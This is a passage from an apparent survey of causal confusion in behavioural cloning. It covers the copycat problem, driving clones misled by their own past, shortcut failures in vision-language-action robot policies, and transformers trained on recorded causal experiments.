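The algorithm fails because the car's previous state and action exactly determine its current position and speed. Observing the present therefore adds nothing to what the past already shows, even though the expert acts on the present. This violates the algorithm's assumption of faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Random pushes on the car would help, because the present state would then contain information that the past did not.

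### The copycat problem

The researchers in these experiments added the previous action to the input, but Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that a clone can often infer it from two successive frames. If a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, repeating the previous action is right at every step but one. A clone that learns to repeat the previous action never sets off. They call this the copycat problem and argue that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion.

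To look for it, they cloned experts on six simulated robots and hid the robots' speeds, so that the clone needed at least two frames to judge how the robot was moving. They trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones whose actions were unusually predictable tended to get lower rewards. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

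Their remedy uses only the demonstrations. One part of the network summarizes the observations, and another predicts the expert's next action from that summary. A third part, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the summary, and the summary is penalized when the adversary succeeds. Since the next action is usually similar to the previous one, removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information. The adversary therefore receives the next action as well, so the penalty applies only to what the summary reveals about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. A second penalty limits the total information in the summary.

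The table gives average rewards, including those of de Haan and colleagues' method when Wen and colleagues allowed it 100 interactions with the environment.

| Robot | Cloning from two frames | Wen and colleagues' method | De Haan and colleagues' method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | could not run | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 1,780 |
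| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | could not run | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −68 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 2,428 |

The new method recovered most of the shortfall on two robots and almost none on Humanoid. On Hopper, as in Pong, the model that was better at predicting recorded actions performed worse when it had to act. A version with only the adversary scored 683, more than twice as much as plain cloning, although its error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times larger.

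This method requires the engineer to know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance. It also brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

Some newer policies have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on two kinds of policy. Policies that output a single best guess were again more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions, were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert and seemed to make too little use of their past actions.

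Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict both past and future actions, which is nearly the reverse of what the adversary does. Performance improved in six simulated tasks. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) tested past-action prediction separately from the rest of their training recipe and found its benefit unclear. An engineer can't know whether a clone relies too much on its past actions without measuring that reliance.

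### Hiding objects at random

A clone can also rely on a wrong cue other than the previous action. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with the scoreboard in Pong. Clones trained on ordinary screens played poorly whether or not the score was visible during play, while clones trained with the score masked played well in both conditions.

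With the paper's remedy, the engineer does not have to identify the nuisance variable. A network first sorts the parts of each image into up to 512 types, which roughly correspond to kinds of object, such as paddles or digits. During cloning, each type has a 50% chance of having all its parts hidden at once, so the policy cannot depend too heavily on any one object.

The researchers tested this on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. They scored random play as 0% and human play as 100%. The mean score rose from 73.2% with plain cloning to 105.6%, but the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In Asterix, the score fell from 292 to 181 points. De Haan and colleagues' method averaged 71.7% without its intervention stage and only slightly more with it, perhaps because the compressed images did not separate the objects well.

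Hiding objects at random does not reveal which ones the expert responded to, as the paper acknowledges. It reduces reliance on the ball as well as on the digit. The method also assumes that the nuisance is a distinct object in an image, so it would not help when the input is a list of joint angles.

### Varying the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the starting state at random before each demonstration, and the expert then acts as usual. For each input, their procedure tests whether any part of the starting state is statistically related to both the input's first value and the expert's next few actions. If no part is related to both, the procedure masks the input.

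In the driving example, the engineer might vary where a pedestrian stands. The pedestrian's position affects both the camera image and the driver's braking, so the procedure keeps the part of the image that shows the pedestrian. The brake light in the first frame is unrelated to the pedestrian's position, because nobody has braked yet, so the procedure masks it. The test works only at the start, because a few frames later the light reflects earlier braking, which depended on where the pedestrian stood.

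Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, this procedure will not mask an input that the expert uses, though it may keep some that the expert ignores. They assume, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule throughout and uses only inputs that reflect the true state. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a coloured square showed the previous action. The procedure found and masked the square, and the clone did nearly as well as one for which the researchers had covered it by hand. The gap was larger with a two-jointed arm, probably because the inputs were not fully disentangled.

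This method needs control over the starting state, measurements of the variables that make up that state, and new demonstrations. It doesn't need rewards or further questions to the expert. The learner remains passive because the engineer chooses the interventions.

### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures come from covariate shift made worse by feedback, rather than from a causal problem. If a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, which leads it to brake again and takes the car further from the situations the expert recorded.

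Their main argument is that de Haan and colleagues' confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed. If the recordings include everything that influenced the expert and cover every combination of inputs, predicting the action from the complete input gives the same result as setting the input in an experiment. Cloning would then find the right policy with unlimited data. It fails in practice because data are limited or the network cannot represent the expert's policy. The remaining errors concentrate where the predictive cue points to the wrong action.

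The invented recording supports both arguments. When the light is on, the driver brakes in 90 out of 100 frames. If someone kept the light on throughout, the driver would still brake only when a pedestrian was there, in 10% of frames. The association between the light and braking is therefore not causal, as de Haan and colleagues say. But in 20 frames, the light is on without a pedestrian or off with one, and in each of them the driver brakes only if a pedestrian is there. A flexible enough network trained on plenty of such frames could learn the right rule without any experiment, as Spencer and colleagues say. No such frames would exist if the light always matched the driver's present action.

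They propose to correct the shift directly. The engineer runs the learner in a simulator, counts how often it reaches each state, and gives more weight to demonstrations of the states it reaches more often than the expert did. A car that follows the light would meet pedestrians with the light off in 100 of every 1,000 frames, compared with 10 for the expert. Those 10 recorded frames would count ten times as much in the next round of training, which would then no longer favor following the light.

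With exact weights, the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task, as with DAgger, and the expert doesn't have to answer further questions. But the method needs an accurate simulator, and it can only reweight states that the expert visited. According to the paper, the learner still has to go back to the expert if it reaches states the expert never visited and the network cannot represent the expert's policy.

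Spencer and colleagues also question the benchmarks. On the standard tasks, with 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. De Haan and colleagues' clones also approached the expert on these tasks without the previous action as input, so these scores don't settle the dispute. More relevantly, Spencer and colleagues write that they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks.

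They concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert acted on something that the recordings omit. Later authors have often distinguished this problem from misleading correlations that arise without any hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, uses "causal confusion" for the second problem.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

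One way to test what causes the gap between the confounded and original versions is to add demonstrations and use a more flexible network. If the gap closes, it came from limited data or a limited network. In De Haan and colleagues' experiments, more demonstrations closed the gap on some tasks but not on others, within the range they tried. A gap that persisted with ample data would suggest a hidden confounder, or a cue that is perfectly correlated with the true cause in the recordings.

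Another test removes feedback from the clone's actions. Suppose someone disconnects the brake light while the expert keeps driving, and a computer records what the clone would have done in each frame. A clone that follows the light would miss all 100 braking frames instead of 10, even though its actions never affect the driving. If the clone's predictions stayed accurate but it still drove badly by itself, reliance on the light could not be the reason. The Pong scoreboard experiment comes close to this test, but the clones played the game themselves, so their mistakes also affected their scores.

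Researchers can also add or remove one input and keep everything else fixed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network that learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a human operator takes over. In a simulated task of attaching a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the corrections. When the small network also received the large model's intended action as an input, the success rate fell to 40%.

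Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and say that more data would not remove it. They prove that the small network can cancel the large model's action and then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. But that is the ordinary cloning problem, which a capable enough network could solve with enough examples, so the result fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation at least as well.

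The simulated ant in a maze most clearly separates the effect of confounding from that of accumulated errors. The ant's compass misleads the imitator when the wind changes. The wind is a hidden confounder, the case that Spencer and colleagues concede. Tagor and colleagues found that imitation methods that ignored the confounding almost never succeeded. A clone restricted to the right inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, which took the ant about 300 time steps, but only 71% in a large maze, which took about 700. With a humanoid robot, which needed more than 1,000 time steps to cross a medium maze, it reached 31%. Choosing the right inputs had dealt with the misleading compass, but small errors still accumulated. Practice in the maze was not enough to fix this. A version of GAIL with the right inputs reached only 13% in the large maze and 0% with the humanoid. Two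 new algorithms in the same paper use the right inputs and learn from both stored demonstrations and the learner's own attempts. They averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks.

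## Tests of driving systems and robots trained on demonstrations

Before de Haan and colleagues planted misleading inputs in simple games, builders of driving systems had already encountered naturally occurring ones. Several groups found that a model trained to imitate drivers drove worse when it was given a record of its own recent past. De Haan and colleagues took this as a sign of causal confusion, since the recent past reveals the driver's previous actions. Researchers have since found similar faults in robots that follow written instructions and have begun to measure which kinds of extra data remove them.

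### Driving with a record of the past

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million recorded frames. Two of the policies had the same design and received an overhead view of the traffic, but one policy's input also showed the path the car had just taken.

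| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's recorded actions, so lower is better. In an intervention, the game's own driver took over because the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. The policy with the past path predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on every measure. Collisions nearly doubled, which would be weak evidence alone because they varied so much, but the distance driven also fell by almost half. A lack of recovery examples probably doesn't fully explain the worse driving, because the researchers added random errors to the expert's driving every 30 seconds and recorded how the expert got back on course.

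Giving a clone the car's speed can cause the same kind of error. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues gave their clones the speed because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

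Their remedy was to make the same network estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushes the network to represent visual cues such as traffic lights and free road, so it depends less on the speedometer. The remedy did not settle the problem, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still examined ways to stop clones from getting stuck.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that extra demonstrations helped less and less, and sometimes made driving worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so longer recordings mostly add more examples of those. Their clones still outperformed the other methods of the time, including in a simulated town they had never seen, but none of the methods tested handled dense traffic well.

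### How vision-language-action models learn

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on networks that have already learned from images and text. According to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers usually make one as follows:

1. Start with a vision-language model, which can describe a picture or answer questions about it.
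2. Train it further on robot demonstrations, mostly recorded while people steered robots remotely. The network receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and learns to output the next several movements. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for its model π0.
3. Fine-tune the result on demonstrations of the intended task with the intended robot.

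The robots are normally trained by behavioural cloning with action chunking. Researchers hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that a robot can pick up an apple on request even if no demonstration included an apple.

Most of these models receive only the current images. According to Kadam and Parsa, this is because long histories take a lot of computation and can lead a policy to rely on false cues, as happened with Wang and colleagues' car.

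### One burger left

A policy without memory has to judge from the scene how much of a task is already done. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how this can go wrong in a simulated task of packing a fast-food order. Every training demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first, so a single remaining burger reliably meant that it was time to pack the fries. When the researchers started the task with only one burger and the same instruction, the policies ignored the burger and reached for the fries.

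The paper's discussion of this test gives no failure rate. The failure happened because the demonstrations fit both the rule "pack the fries when one burger is left" and the rule "pack the fries when a burger is in the package". A few demonstrations that began with one burger, or with three, would have distinguished the two rules.

In a related test, three models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. They succeeded between 40% and 75% of the time with these orders. When the instruction was fries and then a drink, which required only movements they had already practised, they succeeded between 0% and 15% of the time, typically because they went for the burger first.

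In a coffee-making task, the model GR00T N1.6 seems to have learned to move down in response to the word "red". During training, the word went with a downward reach. When the red object was at the top instead, the model chose the right object in only 5% of trials. Guessing between the two objects would have given 50%, so the model was not ignoring the word.

The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, on 100 demonstrations with a real robot arm. One task was to put a lemon and a mangosteen in a basket. When the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen had usually been. When the lemon started in the basket, the arm often froze. These trials show that the fault also occurs outside the simulator, but they do not show how common it is.

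### Following the scene and ignoring the instruction

If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by hiding the instructions throughout training. The resulting policy succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received the instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gave policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, but the policies kept repeating the behaviour they had learned there.

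In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a false cue by filming one group of training tasks only from the left and another only from the right. They then swapped the views for the test. Their basic policy never completed the task in the instruction. It often performed a task that had been filmed from the test view during training, scoring 0.73 on their measure of this substitution. This is stronger evidence that the policy relied on the false cue than a drop in success would be, because a policy that merely found the new view difficult would fail at the task rather than perform a different one.

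Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, trained π0.5 on about 100 demonstrations per task and tested it on a real robot arm. The table compares their results with some of the others. Its figures for moved cameras and new backgrounds are those Kim and colleagues report from LIBERO-Plus, which consists of altered versions of LIBERO, a standard simulator benchmark.

| Change | Policy | Success before | Success after |
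|---|---|---|---|
| Packing steps in a new order, simulated | π0.5 | 52.5% | 5% |
| Packing steps in a new order, simulated | GR00T N1.6 | 57.5% | 15% |
| New scenes, real arm | π0.5 | 71.0% | 23.5% |
| New scenes, real arm | CofactVLA | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Moved camera, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% |
| New background, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 93.6% |

The new scenes in Zhang and colleagues' test included unfamiliar surfaces and objects as well as reworded instructions, so the fall to 23.5% does not measure how often π0.5 ignored its instructions. On one task, moving a tennis ball between plates, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The camera results could also have occurred without reliance on a false cue, because moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, and a policy trained on only one viewpoint may then reach for the wrong place.

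CofactVLA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, computes a second action at each step with the instruction hidden. It then strengthens the part of the ordinary action that is missing from the second, which should be the part that depends on the instruction.

Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, limit the visual information the policy can use. They first train the part that produces movements, giving it the position where the robot's hand should end up instead of images. They then let visual information reach that part only through a channel trained to recover the end position. This raised success rates on LIBERO-Plus by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points across four models, and by 13.3 to 16.7 points in tests on real robots.

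### More demonstrations and different demonstrations

In *PERTURBOT*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested whether more demonstrations of the same kind remove such faults. Their robot had to put a named object into a named container in 50 layouts absent from the training data. The π0.5 model succeeded in 42% of the layouts after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations and in 48% after fine-tuning on 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce in 50 trials.

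Separate tests showed that the underlying errors had hardly changed. An object held near the robot's wrist camera diverted the robot in 68% of trials with the smaller data set and 66% with the larger one. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot still lifted the gripper in 82% of trials with the smaller data set and 80% with the larger one.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to what successful demonstrations have in common. An operator who reaches for a cup brings it close to the wrist camera, so "grasp whatever is close" and "grasp what the instruction names" always produce the same movement. Operators also rarely miss, so in the recordings the gripper almost always lifts the object after closing. Another 500 demonstrations of this kind contain the same two patterns.

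The researchers then altered the training data by pasting distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, writing more detailed instructions, and adding random movements and failed attempts, relabelled with what the robot had done. Success rose to 84%. The robot now reached for the distractor in 20% of trials and lifted an empty gripper in 24%. Training on the altered data with 125 demonstrations matched the results of ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000.

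Pasting an object into an image is an intervention on the policy's input, but nobody observes how the operator would respond to it, so the engineer assumes the operator would have acted the same way. This is reasonable if the object is out of the way. When Liu and colleagues pasted objects only out of the way, success was 52%, compared with 40% when they pasted them anywhere, including in the path of the hand. The remedy therefore depends on causal knowledge that the engineer supplies. Relabelling is limited too, because it cannot teach a robot to reopen its gripper after missing an object if no recording shows this.

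### A correction policy that copies its input

More data would help with the burgers if some of the new recordings contradicted the false cue. Guo and colleagues' correction network has a fault that no recording can contradict. The network's output is an adjustment that the robot adds to the large model's proposed movement. Suppose the model proposes to move the gripper 10 mm to the right and the operator moves it 3 mm. The training target is then 3 − 10 = −7 mm. In general,

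adjustment = operator's movement − model's movement

If the network receives the model's movement as an input, it can get the second term exactly by reversing the sign of that input. It then has to predict the first term, the operator's whole movement, from the images, and the model's proposal cancels out.

Unlike reliance on the brake light, this copying is part of an exact solution to the training problem, and Guo and colleagues prove this for any training set. More recordings could make the network better at imitating the operator, but they would not train it to build on the large model. It has to learn the task from only a few corrections, in the situations that the large model could not handle.

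Guo and colleagues solve the problem by giving the network only the size of the model's proposed movement. They tested this on a real robot pushing three kinds of plug into a power strip. With their method, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate of π0.5 from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the whole model on two hours of corrections, with a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over, raised it to only 20.0%. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

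### Broad training and unfamiliar homes

Most of these failures occurred in policies that researchers had fine-tuned on a few narrow tasks. Models with broader training can do much better in unfamiliar places, and Kadam and Parsa report that some company-built models now clean homes that were not in their training data. π0.5 is the best-documented case in their survey. Its developers trained versions without certain kinds of data and found that demonstrations from other robots and other places were important for success in new homes. Web images and text mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and their effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

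The benefit of varied training data is easier to measure in simulation. On the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, π0.5 trained only on tidy scenes succeeded 46.0% of the time in scenes with random clutter, lighting and textures. Training on both kinds of scene raised this to 76.8%, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite.

Demonstrations from varied settings help keep a policy from relying on correlations that hold in only some of them. If the cups are left of the sink in one kitchen and right of it in the next, a policy cannot rely on the sink to find them. This variation is useful even if nobody planned it. But adding more homes does not break a correlation that holds in all of them. If operators everywhere lift after closing the gripper, recordings from a thousand kitchens will not show what to do when the gripper misses the object.

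General-purpose models can also handle some changes that defeat cloned policies. Guo and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot by choosing target positions for its gripper. They chose one task, putting a mug in a microwave from varied starting positions and camera views, because π0.5 did badly on it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time without any corrections. It always failed to attach a camera to a tripod until the researchers described an operator's corrections in its prompt, which raised its success rate to 50%. These results show that broad knowledge can make up for a lack of task-specific practice, but they are not evidence about cloning, because GPT-6 Astra did not learn the tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations.

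### What robots gain from their own trials

A robot that attempts a task itself can learn how its actions turn out, including actions that no expert would have taken. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, introduced a method called RECAP that uses this experience:

1. Train a policy on a large collection of recorded data, including demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with people taking over at times to correct it.
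3. Train a second network to predict how well an attempt will go from a given situation.
4. Label each recorded action by how much better or worse things went than predicted.
5. Train the policy to produce actions that match a given label, then ask it for good ones.

Robots trained with RECAP folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The failure rate is better evidence of what the robot learned, since a robot can complete more tasks just by hesitating less. Training combined the robot's own attempts with human corrections, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

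A recording of a correction usually begins with the mistake that made it necessary, so a policy that imitates the whole recording may learn to make the mistake first. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the mistake and trains on what follows. A second stage uses the complete recordings, with mistakes labelled as low in value and corrections as high. In tests with deliberate disturbances, such as a shifted object, average success rose from 20% to 75%.

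Only part of this gain can come from the robot's own trials. Some of the recordings started from failures of a trained policy, but many started from failures the researchers caused on purpose. A planning program or a human operator supplied the corrections. The policy therefore learned much of what to do after a mistake passively, from interventional data.

Practice can also be slow when a robot has little prior training. In Guo and colleagues' plug test, the HIL-SERL method learned from two hours of demonstrations and then from its own attempts, with a reward only for success. It succeeded in 3.3% of trials. Unlike the other methods, it did not start from π0.5, so the result is better evidence of the value of prior training than of practice.

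### What the benchmarks and trials can support

Standard simulator benchmarks would have revealed few of these faults. One of them, LIBERO, keeps the camera and the scenes nearly constant. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning*, a model scored 97.2% on LIBERO with the paper's robot and image-text pretraining and 97.4% without it. The difference appeared on CALVIN, which tests policies in surroundings missing from their training data. The model completed an average of 4.09 tasks in a row, out of a possible five, with the pretraining and 3.67 without it.

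Altered benchmarks are better at showing that a fault exists, because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They are a poor guide to how often the fault would matter in ordinary use. In Kim and colleagues' training data, the camera view was perfectly correlated with the type of task, so their score of 0.73 measures how a policy behaves when a false cue was perfectly reliable in training, not how many such cues a typical collection of demonstrations contains.

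Trials on real robots avoid the simplifications of a simulator but usually cover few tasks. The developers of a new method also tend to choose the tasks and train the policy they compare it with. π0.5 succeeded 71.0% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' familiar scenes, 42% in Liu and colleagues' new layouts and 10.0% with Guo and colleagues' plugs. These figures depend on the tasks and the fine-tuning as much as on the model, so none is a general success rate. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Liu and colleagues ran every policy on the same 50 layouts, and the gap between 48% success with twice the demonstrations and 84% with altered ones is too large to be due to chance. Physical Intelligence's gains also show that practice can improve a cloned policy, but the largest came on some of its hardest tasks, where cloning had left the most room for improvement.

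## Neural networks trained on recorded experiments

Recordings of tasks such as steering a robot arm towards a cup contain few tests of cause and effect, because the operator is not trying to find out what the arm does. Several groups have instead trained networks on recorded experiments. Most used small artificial worlds, where researchers know the true causal graph and can check a network's answers against it.

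### Copying an expert who experiments

Lampinen and colleagues describe an expert that tests every variable in a system and then uses the results to reach a goal. Behavioural cloning can easily learn the testing routine because the routine hardly varies between demonstrations.

Using test results is harder to copy because the right action depends on them, and a new causal graph can produce results unlike any in training. But a clone that has run the same tests has all the information the expert had, which also rules out self-delusion. This means success is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained this way will achieve it.

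The main experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new graph and new strengths of influence in each episode. The agent had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and saw all the values before and after each step. A cue then indicated which variable it had to make as high as possible. The researchers trained the agent by behavioural cloning of an expert that solved these episodes optimally. The agent's memory was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

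The demonstrations covered 1,277 graphs, and D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of them. An expert trying to raise E therefore never had a reason to set D. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and in the hardest condition the best action was to set D. The agent had a separate input and output for each variable, so its design did not carry what it had learned about C and E over to D and E. It still earned close to the highest possible reward.

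Simpler rules could have earned some of that reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them. One rule repeats whichever test gave the target variable its highest value. A second repeats the test that changed the target most, reversing the sign of the action if the target fell. The other two use only correlations among the observed values, with and without controlling for the remaining variables. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than any of these rules did.

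A simplified example shows how the second rule can fail. In these systems, when a variable's inputs add up to a negative number, its value is only a fifth of that sum. Suppose E starts at zero, its only input is 1.5 × D, and there is no noise. If the test sets D to −4, the input is −6 and E falls only to −1.2. Setting E itself to 4 changes it more, so the rule leads to that action, even though setting D to 4 would have raised E to 6.

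### What the copied strategy depends on

The agent has to be able to intervene when it is in use. Lampinen and colleagues also trained some agents with no testing phase and others that could only watch the variables during it. The agents that watched did better than those with no testing phase, but both did much worse than agents that could intervene, even on graphs of the kind they had trained on.

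The agents also needed varied demonstrations to generalize well. With 428 possible graphs in training instead of 1,277, they did less well on new graphs. With 195, they did poorly and showed signs of overfitting as training went on. Changing the form of the equations hurt performance less, since agents trained on linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

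Testing every variable becomes impractical as their number grows. In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and the expert tested only those. The agent learned to test only the relevant five, even in combinations it had never seen an expert test. However, a cue marked the relevant variables, so the agent did not have to choose which ones to test, which is a large part of the work in a laboratory.

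Behavioural cloning does not always produce a good experimenter. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kosoy and colleagues on learning general assumptions about how causes work, in which it performed poorly. A related method did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore. Lampinen and colleagues trained their own agents on unlimited demonstrations by an expert that always ran informative tests, and they used small causal graphs without feedback loops. They expect agents that also learn actively to develop more robust strategies.

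### Explanations and confounded demonstrations

A second set of tasks required the agent to work from images. It moved around a room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one particular property, but it wasn't told which property. It had a magic wand that could change one feature of an object. To test shape, for example, it could turn one of several squares into a triangle, pick up the triangle and see whether it got a reward. After three such trials, it lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different property.

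During training, the agent also had to predict sentences explaining what had happened, such as one stating that the correct property was shape and that the object was the only square. It then coped with new combinations of features and with episodes in which testing each of the three properties meant changing one object and picking up a different one. In training, at most two properties at a time had required this. Agents trained without explanations learned and generalized much less well.

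Lampinen and colleagues also removed the wand and trained agents on demonstrations in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so three rules fit the demonstrations equally well. Some agents had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, while others had to predict explanations about another property. In the test, a different object was unique in each property, and the agents almost always chose the object that was unique in the property their explanations had mentioned.

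The explanations must have caused this difference, because the demonstrations supported all three rules equally. So the agents got their answer from whoever wrote the explanations. If only shape had mattered, an agent trained on explanations about colour would have picked the wrong object just as reliably. Toddlers got the same kind of help from the sentence "The block can make it go", which would have misled them if false.

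Explanations have also helped outside such games. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on data with strong misleading correlations, and the models that received the reasons for the right answers did best on clean test data. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), language models learned to judge qualities of text such as naturalness, and they usually did better on other data sets if their training examples included explanations. The second result is weaker evidence about causal learning because the researchers did not vary which feature the explanations named.

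The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers reasoned that demonstrations show a model what to do but not why, so they trained a language model on texts explaining its intended values before showing it examples of the desired behaviour. The model then kept to those values better in situations its training had not included.

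### Experimenting after reading four examples

A network may also pick up an experimental strategy from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Lampinen and colleagues turned the object task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four solved episodes in which the correct property was always one of the same two, while in the test the correct property was the third.

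Chinchilla could generalize to the third property only if the solved episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably with both. The researchers had chosen the best of ten candidate prompts by testing them on the two familiar properties, so the model may do worse with an ordinary prompt.

Chinchilla did much worse at identifying texture as the correct property when the expert in its examples stopped testing as soon as it had the answer. In the original examples, the expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture, even after finding the answer. The four shortened examples never showed two failed tests in a row or any test of texture.

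### Causal models learned from synthetic text

A network can also learn about particular causal systems from recorded experiments, without running any experiments itself. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested this with 59,049 small systems of four variables, each governed by equations of the form

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij V_i

where U_j is a little random noise and every coefficient w is −1, 0 or 1. They described these systems in an artificial language and trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. A four-letter code identified each system.

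The training text had two kinds of lines. One recorded up to two interventions on a system and the noisy values that followed. The other gave the exact answer to a counterfactual question about what values the variables would have had if someone had set some of them differently. For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise, and V₁ was 1 and V₂ was 1.3. The noise must have been 0.3, so if someone had set V₁ to −2, V₂ would have been −1.7.

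For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained records of interventions but no counterfactual answers. The network answered counterfactual questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Its error was about the same (0.017) for the systems whose counterfactual answers had appeared in training. It had evidently learned the coefficients of the 1,000 systems from the recorded interventions, and had learned from the other systems how to answer counterfactual questions.

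To see what the network had stored, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the coefficients from its internal activity. In the seventh of its twelve layers, the classifiers were right between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the coefficient, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then changed the activity so that a classifier read one coefficient as 1 instead of 0. The network's predictions shifted to match the altered equations, so it was using this information to answer. The paper illustrates the change with only one question, so it is unclear how reliably such edits work.

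These results contradict Pearl's claim that a system trained to predict data cannot get beyond associations. They are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text contained interventions as well as correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 systems. The systems also belonged to a very restricted class in which variables could influence only later ones and there were no hidden confounders. Anyone who knew this could estimate the coefficients from observational data alone, by regressing each variable on the ones before it. Ordinary text seldom comes with guarantees about causal order and confounding, or with thousands of exact answers to counterfactual questions.

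### Learning the parts of a causal system

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* tested existing language models in a setting closer to their normal training. The researchers built a causal world out of true-or-false variables, described what happened in it as text and fine-tuned the models on the descriptions. They then asked three kinds of question. An invented building in which smoke sets off an alarm and the alarm opens the doors shows how these differ:

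- **Prediction.** There is smoke. Does the alarm sound?
- **Association.** The doors are open. How likely is it that there is smoke?
- **Intervention.** Someone props the doors open. How likely is it that there is smoke?

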